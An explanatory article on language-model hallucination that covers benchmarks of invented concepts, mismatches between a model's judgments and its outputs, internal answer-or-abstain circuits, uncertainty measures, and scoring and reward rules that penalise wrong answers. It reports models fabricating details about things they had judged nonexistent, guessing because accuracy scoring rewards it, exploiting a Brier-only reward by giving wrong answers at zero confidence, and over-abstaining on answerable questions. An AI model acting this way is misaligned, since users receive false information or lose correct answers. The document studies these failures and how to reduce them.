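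*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* takes up this question within the same framework.

A 2026 paper proves that for every hallucination rate, there is a list of candidates from which a generator can produce text at that rate but no lower. The same holds when one also fixes how much of the valid text the generator must cover. The paper leaves open when a generator can cover more of the valid text by accepting more errors.

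The trade-off disappears if the generator also sees invalid examples labeled as such. In the whole-number case, it can treat every number as valid until it sees one labeled invalid, such as −80. There must then be a lowest valid number above −80, and further valid examples will eventually reveal it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with labeled examples of both kinds, a generator can achieve both consistency and breadth for every list of candidates in their framework. They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which can show a model what is false as well as what is true. Ordinary pretraining provides text to imitate but does not label the falsehoods.

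## When a model recognises a falsehood but still produces it

A language model can correctly answer that something does not exist and then describe it in detail when another question assumes it exists. This is consistent with the is-it-valid theorem, which does not imply that a model that recognises errors will avoid generating them. To find out how often a model produces errors it can recognise, researchers ask it about the same subject twice, once for a judgment and once for content.

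### Questions about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest such test. A program made up terms by swapping words in real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It also joined pieces of real names into new ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike". Jung and Gonen then discarded every name that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. This left over 62,000 invented concepts.

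Some of their questions ask for a judgment, such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" Others assume the invented thing is real and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded whether each response abstained. Expressing doubt or pointing out a problem with the question counted as abstaining. The grader needed no answer key, because any information about an invented thing is made up. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions on which the tested model did not abstain. For the existence question, not abstaining means treating the thing as real.

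Across six small, widely used open models, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether a concept exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means.

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
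| Mistral (7B) | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

These rates give only a minimum for how often a model rejected a concept and also described it. Gemma 3 explained the meaning of 86.7% of the concepts but accepted only 46.5% as real, so it rejected and still explained at least 40% of them. For the six models together, the minimum is about 17%.

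Gemma 3 raises the averages a lot. Without it they would be 10.2% and 22.8%, so the second would still be more than twice the first. Llama 3.1 is a partial exception, since it made up a date far less often than it accepted a concept as real. A false presupposition in the question therefore doesn't always lead to fabrication. Jung and Gonen suggest that the kind of answer matters too, because a question about meaning is more open-ended than one about a date or place.

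The gap was much wider in some larger models and in models that write out their reasoning first. On a subset of 1,060 invented terms, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting accepted 4% as real but explained the meaning of 55%. Llama 3 (70B) accepted fewer of the terms than the 8B version did (10.9% against 14.3%) but explained nearly twice as many (50.9% against 26.4%), so comparing the two only on whether they accepted the terms as real would favour the one that fabricated more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a wide gap on invented terms (2.8% accepted, 35.0% explained) but none on invented events and works (29.3% and 28.6%).

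A model that rejected every concept, real or not, would get a perfect score on this test, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most of the models abstained much less on these. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 did best on the invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more than the others on real ones, so some of their success came from abstaining more in general.

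Abstaining didn't always prevent fabrication, either. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented details in 11. For example, Qwen 3 correctly flagged a "Delta Air train crash" as doubtful but then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

People rarely ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, so the results matter mainly as a guide to how models handle obscure things that do exist. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates over 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with rates for rare real concepts (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) and at 0.32 with rates for common ones. This fits the singleton argument about rare facts. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps with invented names because it returns nothing.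 It may help less with rare real names, since it returns a few results for them.

### Judging an answer and giving one

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Terven and colleagues later took this score from Qwen3-14B. On 1,784 answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one 78% of the time (an AUROC of 0.78). On 349 answers to questions from another collection, NQ-Open, the figure was 65%. So the model could sometimes recognize its own errors after making them, but not reliably.

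In 2023, West and colleagues argued for the opposite imbalance, which they called the generative AI paradox. They claimed that a model can produce expert-quality work without understanding it as well as a person who could produce the same work. The two views are compatible, since whether judging is easier than producing depends on the task. Checking a proposed birthday against a half-remembered season is easier than naming the date, but answering a question about a paragraph can be harder than writing a plausible paragraph.

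Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found failures of the second kind in ten leading models of the time. Each model produced an output to a specification and then judged whether the output met it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, but sometimes chose another option when it had to answer the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a soccer field and later answered that the line did not have all of them.

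Mancoridis and Hitzig scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89 when a model had to give a valid example of a concept and then recognize it as valid, but 0.67 when it had to give an invalid example and recognize it as invalid. These scores are easy to collect because they require no answer key, but without one, a disagreement doesn't show which of the two outputs was wrong. In *PhantomBench* the judgment was right and the description was wrong, but a model can also produce something correct and then reject it.

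Some apparent disagreements between a model's answers and its judgements aren't contradictions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good judge should accept both, but nobody would expect a model to name them equally often. The probability of generating an answer depends on how common its words are as well as on whether it is right.

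They derive a correction by imagining an agent with consistent beliefs. Let p_V be the probability it gives to an answer *y* being correct, p_G the probability that it gives *y* when asked for a correct answer, and p_G′ the probability that it gives *y* when asked for an incorrect one. Then

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r

where *r* compares how readily the agent uses *y* as a wrong answer when it believes *y* is wrong with how readily it uses *y* as a right answer when it believes *y* is right. If both depend only on how common the wording is, *r* is about 1. The odds that *y* is correct are then about p_G / p_G′.

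Here is how this might work with made-up probabilities:

| Answer | When asked for a noble gas | When asked for something that is not one | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helium | 0.4 | 0.001 | 400 |
| Oganesson | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 400 |
| Nitrogen | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

By raw probability, nitrogen, which is not a noble gas, beats oganesson, which is. The ratio puts them in the right order.

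Rodriguez and colleagues tested two versions of the correction. The simpler one divides the probability of a response given the prompt by its probability without any prompt. On a task that involved following formatting instructions, this raised Gemma 2 (9B)'s AUROC for ranking correct responses above incorrect ones from 0.58 to 0.81. The improvement came without retraining, so part of the gap between judging and generating was due to how the gap was measured. Training with the correction narrowed it further. But the tasks tested instruction following, Python code and category membership rather than facts about people or events, and the researchers did not show that the trained models' top answers became more accurate.

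Other studies look for information that a model holds but doesn't state. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong evidence that language models encode more facts in their parameters than they express in their outputs, which it calls hidden knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tests a Classical Chinese language model on 92 descriptions of historical events. It measures perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for fabricated events as for real ones, so the model's probabilities separated the two, but its answers did not. The model used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it had the information to answer, apparently because such phrases are a rhetorical convention in classical texts.

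One would expect that last result from a model that imitates its training text. Such a model writes "perhaps" where the texts do, and the people who wrote those texts were not describing gaps in the model's information.

As models improve, their ability to judge answers may grow faster than their ability to produce them. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports this pattern for hard questions, although the trend is noisy and a model that answers better doesn't always judge better. Hard questions also make judging look easier than it is, because nearly all the answers are wrong and a validator can usually match human reviewers by rejecting everything. The benchmark's automatic validator rejected every answer from three of the four models whose answers human reviewers checked, and the reviewers agreed every time. For the fourth model, which had one correct answer, the validator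 passed 12% of answers. It still agreed with the reviewers 92% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.47.

### Inside the network

A network can answer a question even when it contains a signal that the question can't be answered. To find out why, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that determine whether it answers. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three collections that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions whose supporting document is missing.

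Just before the model generates the first token of its response, they take the highest score of any token that could start an ordinary answer and subtract the highest score of any token that starts an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". The difference, or margin, predicts an answer if it is positive and an abstention if it is negative. This prediction matched what the model wrote in 97.6% of cases. In one example, Qwen 3.5 (4B) had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining one.

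The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished them with an average AUROC of 0.81. The network therefore carries information about whether it can answer. Still, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

A transformer, the type of network these models use, computes its scores in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. The outputs of the heads and MLPs are added together, so Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into a contribution from each part. They fitted every head and MLP with an adjustable gate and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then tuned the gates twice more, once under pressure to open them all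 and once under pressure to close them all. The gates that resisted this pressure identified the parts that matter, a median of 5.2% of the total.

Some of these parts promote answering, and they tend to sit in earlier layers than the parts that promote abstaining. By the time most of the abstaining parts act, the margin is already well above zero, and they often fail to bring it back down.

Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of the network's abstaining parts by up to three. The models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but abstained on 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%. Amplifying the answering parts had the reverse effect. In both cases the two error rates added up to about the same as before (61% to 63%), so the changes traded one error for the other. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold nearly eliminated false abstentions. But the models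 still gave some false answers even when the abstaining parts were amplified a thousandfold.

The results of removing parts matched expectations less well. As expected, removing the abstaining parts flipped more decisions from abstaining to answering than the reverse. But removing the answering parts had the same effect, and more strongly. Those parts seem to help the network distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so "answering parts" is only a rough label.

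Reading the network gave a more useful result than altering it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the contributions of these parts, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did alone. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. The published averages imply that false answers fell less, from 29.6% of unanswerable questions to about 24%.

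The method generalized fairly well, improving on the models' own decisions in all 24 combinations of 12 models and two new question collections, by 6.9 points on average. Two of the models were larger, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. However, the researchers had to locate the relevant parts separately in each model, which requires access to its weights. They also studied only questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them. A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because it has a correct answer that the model lacks. The results don't show whether the same parts are responsible when a model makes up a birthday.

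### Sampling several answers

Most users can't see inside a network, but they can ask it the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers will probably differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed this idea in *Nature* in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, typically using another model that judges whether one sentence implies another. It then computes

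semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the probability, or simply of the samples, in group *c*. The answers "March 7", "7 March" and "03-07" form a single group, so their semantic entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups. Their semantic entropy is log 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible for three samples. A system that withheld answers with high semantic entropy would have withheld all of them.

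The method suits the kind of error that the singleton argument predicts. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has only a 1 in 365 chance of giving the same date twice in a row. Farquhar and colleagues targeted these arbitrary errors, which they called confabulations.

Semantic entropy, like any check that relies on disagreement between samples, cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model that has learned the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may repeat it in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a model's most probable answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all share its meaning.

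The number of errors in this class depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. The paper uses a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 90%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all 15 samples are wrong is about 21%. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance that all 15 are wrong rises to about 83%. A low temperature can therefore hide uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

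Having a model check its own answer has the same problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared how consistently ten models judged their own outputs with how often those models repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in realistic medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. A rise of 0.1 in the agreement score was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake. This pattern appeared between models, but not between medical concepts within one model. With only ten models, the result is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, though it is better evidence that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

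### Right answers that a check withholds

Inconsistent answers can also all be correct. If a model is asked three times to name a noble gas and answers helium, neon and argon, its semantic entropy is as high as if it had invented three different birthdays for one person. A system that withholds inconsistent answers would withhold these too.

Terven and colleagues measured this kind of cost with P(True), which judges a single answer rather than comparing several. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the software showed an answer only if its score passed a threshold of 65% or 85%. They compared the raw score with one that they had calibrated on 500 other questions. They also trained a selector, a copy of the model adjusted on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. Their averages over the two thresholds work out as follows:

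| Of every 100 questions | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Nothing shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Calibrated score | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Calibrating the score cut the wrong answers from 25 to 5, but it also withheld 30 right answers that the raw score had shown. At the 85% threshold, the calibrated score showed only 2 answers out of 2,000. The selector showed about 10 more right answers per 100 questions than the calibrated score, with almost no change in the number of wrong ones, because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. This raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

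The improvement carried over only partly to NQ-Open, which the selector had not trained on. The selector showed answers to 9.5% of those questions, and 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong. Some of these may have been right, because the software accepted only answers that exactly matched one on a list. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with the help of ChatGPT and found that 40 the software had marked as errors were correct.

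### Uncertainty and hallucination compared

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty against labeled hallucinations. They used three small open models (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2) on four tasks: text based on a supplied source, short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about invented things. The table shows how well a few of the methods gave bad responses higher uncertainty scores than good ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over the three models.

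| | Text based on a source | Short answers | Long answers | Invented things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens in the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability measures whether the other tokens the model might have chosen would have changed the meaning of the claim. It was among the most dependable methods, but no method did well everywhere. Semantic entropy was useful for questions with short answers, like the one in the birthday example. On text based on a source, it scored below 0.5, so responses with unsupported content tended to get slightly lower uncertainty scores than responses without any. A model can add the same unsupported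 detail every time it writes a summary.

On source-based text, counting the tokens in a response detected unsupported passages as well as any other method, although it doesn't estimate uncertainty. Longer responses have more chances to include an error. For the larger Llama 2 model, the share of responses with any unsupported passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, the token count was almost useless for detecting them. Some of the other methods still worked within these groups for Mistral, but they did much worse for the two Llama models.

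A method's success on one task also poorly predicted its success on another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different tasks, tau averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. Anyone who wants to use one of these methods to catch fabrications therefore has to test it on the task they will use it for. Even then, most of its warnings may be false alarms if fabrications are rare.

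All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the smaller Llama 2 model accepted the false premise in 96% of the questions about invented things. Newer models may have more usable signals. P(True) was no better than chance on short answers here but reached 0.78 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. However, semantic entropy did no better on the ten newer models that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Its AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions averaged 0.53, compared with 0.86 for the small network that used the models' internal signals.

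## Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

A model scored by accuracy gets no credit for abstaining when it is unsure, even if it has a good signal of its own uncertainty. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a probability *q* of being right is worth *q* points on average, and "I don't know" is worth 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday, worth 1/365 of a point on average, therefore scores better than abstaining.

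Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. If one of a finite list of responses is correct, at least one of them must have some chance of being correct, and giving that response beats abstaining. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing.

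### Two models on SimpleQA

In an article accompanying the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

On an accuracy leaderboard, o4-mini, the older model, would rank two points ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A very small penalty for wrong answers would reverse the order. If each wrong answer subtracted *L* points, o4-mini would score 24 − 75*L* per 100 questions and the newer model 22 − 26*L*. The scores are equal when *L* is about 0.04, so o4-mini comes first only if a wrong answer does less than a twenty-fourth as much harm as a right answer does good.

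The newer model might also have scored lower because it knew less. To check this, Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the *Nature* paper, which calls the newer model GPT-5-mini. On the plain questions, it got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. They then added a line to each question telling the model to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, which showed that it had been behind because it declined so many questions.

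By the same figures, GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions when told to guess, of which roughly 6 were right and 56 were wrong. A user who wanted reliable answers would have been better off with the abstentions.

### How common this scoring is

For the preprint, Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular benchmarks treated abstention in mid-2025. The benchmarks came from four leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model has to fix a fault in real software, and it gets the same score for submitting a patch that fails the tests as for admitting that it couldn't find the fault.

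The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a fabricated answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and HELM's full collection includes tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. But developers publish results on the surveyed benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among others.

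Kalai and colleagues argue that tests influence models through developers, who choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure how much of today's fabrication comes from it. Scoring by accuracy can also influence a model more directly, through reinforcement learning, in which software samples responses from the model, gives each a reward, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded responses more likely. A common version used to improve reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. The reward is then accuracy itself, and abstaining during training gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

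Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this does not solve the problem because it does not measure how often the model gives a user something false. Kalai and colleagues object that a model stating 0% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they were all right.

### Putting a price on errors

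Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. An answer with a probability *q* of being right then has an average score of q − L·(1 − q), and

q − L·(1 − q) > 0 exactly when q > L / (1 + L)

A test designer can make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t* by setting L = t/(1 − t), which makes the right-hand side equal to *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The table gives the average score for answering.

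| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

A designer can get the same result without negative scores by giving 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. If abstaining earns 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving, and one with a 70% chance isn't.

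Exams for people have long used such rules. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples. In AI testing, the AA-Omniscience index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so its threshold is 50%.

They also propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as exam papers do for students. They call a question with the scoring written into it "open rubric" and one without it "closed rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do better at high penalties and a bold one at low penalties, so no single model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every penalty by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, which they call behavioral calibration.

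Unlike confidence calibration, behavioral calibration doesn't require the model to state a probability. An auditor can test it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. But getting 75% of its answers right at a threshold of 0.75 doesn't show that a model is behaviorally calibrated. It could reach that average with half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 55%, and it should have abstained on the questions where its confidence was 55%.

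### Chow's rule

The idea of a threshold for answering comes from work on classifiers. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of labeling it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and *d* for a rejection. If the best label has probability *q* of being correct, the expected penalty for using it is 1 − *q*, so the system should reject the input when *q* is less than 1 − *d*. If the penalty for a rejection is a quarter of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 75%. A mail filter that leaves a message unsorted when its best label is less than 75% likely to be correct follows Chow's rule, as does a chatbot that abstains at the same threshold.

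The rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are right. A classifier that assigns 99% probability to every label it chooses but is right 90% of the time would label everything, even at a threshold of 95%.

Terven and colleagues describe this kind of selective answering with two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and plotting one against the other shows how much coverage is lost for each reduction in risk.

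In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 had 95% confidence (51 of them right) and 40 had 65% (28 right). With a threshold between those two confidence levels, coverage is 60% and the risk is 9/60, or 15%. If the system shows every answer, coverage is 100% and the risk is 21%. The system could have covered 79% of the questions with no errors if its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If it had given every answer the same confidence, it could only have shown all of them or none.

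The shape of this curve, like AUROC, depends only on how well the confidence ranks the answers. When someone asks for a particular threshold, calibration determines where on the curve the system ends up.

To compare systems at a threshold *t*, Terven and colleagues give 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the penalty rule again, with every score multiplied by 1 − t. The average per question is

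score = coverage · (1 − risk − t)

The score is positive only if the share of answers that are right exceeds *t*. On NQ-Open, only 57% of the answers shown by the trained selector for Qwen3-14B counted as right. This was below *t*, so the selector scored lower than a system that never answers.

### Hiding and stating the penalty

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They tested four leading models of early 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, then receives both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

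Their published scores at penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to work out how many answers were right and wrong when the questions didn't mention scoring.

| Of every 100 questions | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

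For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. Accuracy counts only the right answers, so the score fell from 0.71 to 0.61, and a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have dropped the check. With the other three models, the check also removed many more wrong answers than right ones and lowered accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. With no penalty for errors, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 without the check and 0.73 with it. With a penalty of 1, it scored 0.46 without the check and 0.55 with it. The check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

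At zero penalty, the instructions required the models always to guess, so the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. A second answer to choose from can help when guessing is required, so the gain there doesn't show that abstaining improves scores. At a penalty of 1, the check also raised every model's score when the questions did not mention the penalty (from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro). So the penalty was enough to make the check worthwhile, even without being mentioned.

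Stating the penalty helped even without any check. With errors losing 1 point in both cases, GPT-5 scored 0.05 on the plain questions and 0.18 when the questions stated the penalty. Grok 4 scored 0.02 and 0.22. One sentence in the prompt was enough to make these models abstain more selectively than they did by default. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded to the opposite instruction. It had declined about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess.

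The models did much worse at the higher penalties of 3 and 9, where all four had negative scores without the check. A program that always output "I don't know" would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, even though the models had been told that answering improves the expected score only above that level. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. This is strong evidence of overconfidence on SimpleQA, whose questions are hard to answer from memory. It is weaker evidence of overconfidence on questions that models usually get right.

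### Objections to stated penalties

Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, which is why Kalai and colleagues concede that closed-rubric questions are closer to real use. A model that withholds uncertain answers when the prompt states a penalty may still guess when it doesn't. A company could put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question. But the company would have to choose the threshold, and no single one can suit every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

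Another worry is that penalties will produce models that abstain too much. A model that always abstains scores 0 at any penalty, and at a penalty of 3 or more it would have beaten four of the best models of early 2026. Abstaining can already earn a model a high place in rankings by hallucination rate. In one Artificial Analysis listing that includes very small models, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers, so it must decline nearly all the questions to get such a rate.

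Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can sometimes identify its limits more easily than a larger one. A model that has no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has some must work out which questions it can answer. But users also need answers, so an abstention score is useful only alongside a measure of how many questions the model answers correctly.

Instructions to abstain can also make a model withhold some correct answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, most of which they could not properly answer from the text supplied. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut its hallucinations from 30% of the questions to none, but it also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Ten questions are too few to show how common this problem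 is.

A third difficulty is that many useful responses don't count as right, wrong or an abstention. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and informative answer to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, but none of those three labels fits it well. The scheme also penalizes a date that is one day off as much as one that is six months off. Kalai and colleagues call their own three categories "a false trichotomy" and defend them as an improvement on two. That defense seems fair for short questions with one answer, but the three categories don't help much with a biography, where a model can drop one doubtful detail and keep the rest.

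### Training a model to state its confidence

If a score rewards the right behavior, developers can also use it as a training reward. Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by training models to give an answer together with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (y − c)²

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 0% scores 0. If the answer has probability *a* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the average reward is 2*ac* − *c*², which reaches its maximum of *a*² when *c* equals *a*. The model can therefore increase its average reward both by stating its confidence honestly and by finding a better answer.

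Suppose a system shows the answer whenever *c* is at least *t*, and we score the result with Terven and colleagues' rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the average gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Training a model to state calibrated confidence therefore amounts to training it for every error penalty at once.

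The first term of the reward is essential. Without it, a model can get a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues described the same loophole for calibration error. Models can learn to exploit it in training. In one set of results from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained on the Brier score alone had an ECE of less than 0.01 and an accuracy of 0.6%. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 44% and an ECE of 0.46. Combining correctness with the Brier score improved both, to 66% and 0.07.

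### Training a model to follow a threshold

A model trained this way still needs other software to compare its confidence with a threshold t and withhold the answer when the confidence is too low. He and colleagues wanted the model itself to withhold answers, based on a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier with the penalty t/(1 − t), using a random threshold for each training question, but their model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold.

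He and colleagues traced the failure to a detail of a popular training method, group relative policy optimization. The method samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. The rewards are 1 and −1 if the penalty for an error is 1 point, and 1 and −9 if it is 9 points. After the division, the right answers get 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73 in both cases. The model can therefore learn from the size of the penalty only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

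If all eight responses are abstentions, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that abstains on everything would therefore get no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with this kind of collapse in training with error penalties.

He and colleagues removed the division. On its own, this made training unstable, because a wrong answer loses 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 but only about 0.11 at a threshold of 0.1, while a right answer earns 1 point at both. So they gradually scaled down the rewards and penalties for high thresholds during training. Multiplying all the rewards and penalties for one threshold by the same positive number doesn't change when answering is the better choice.

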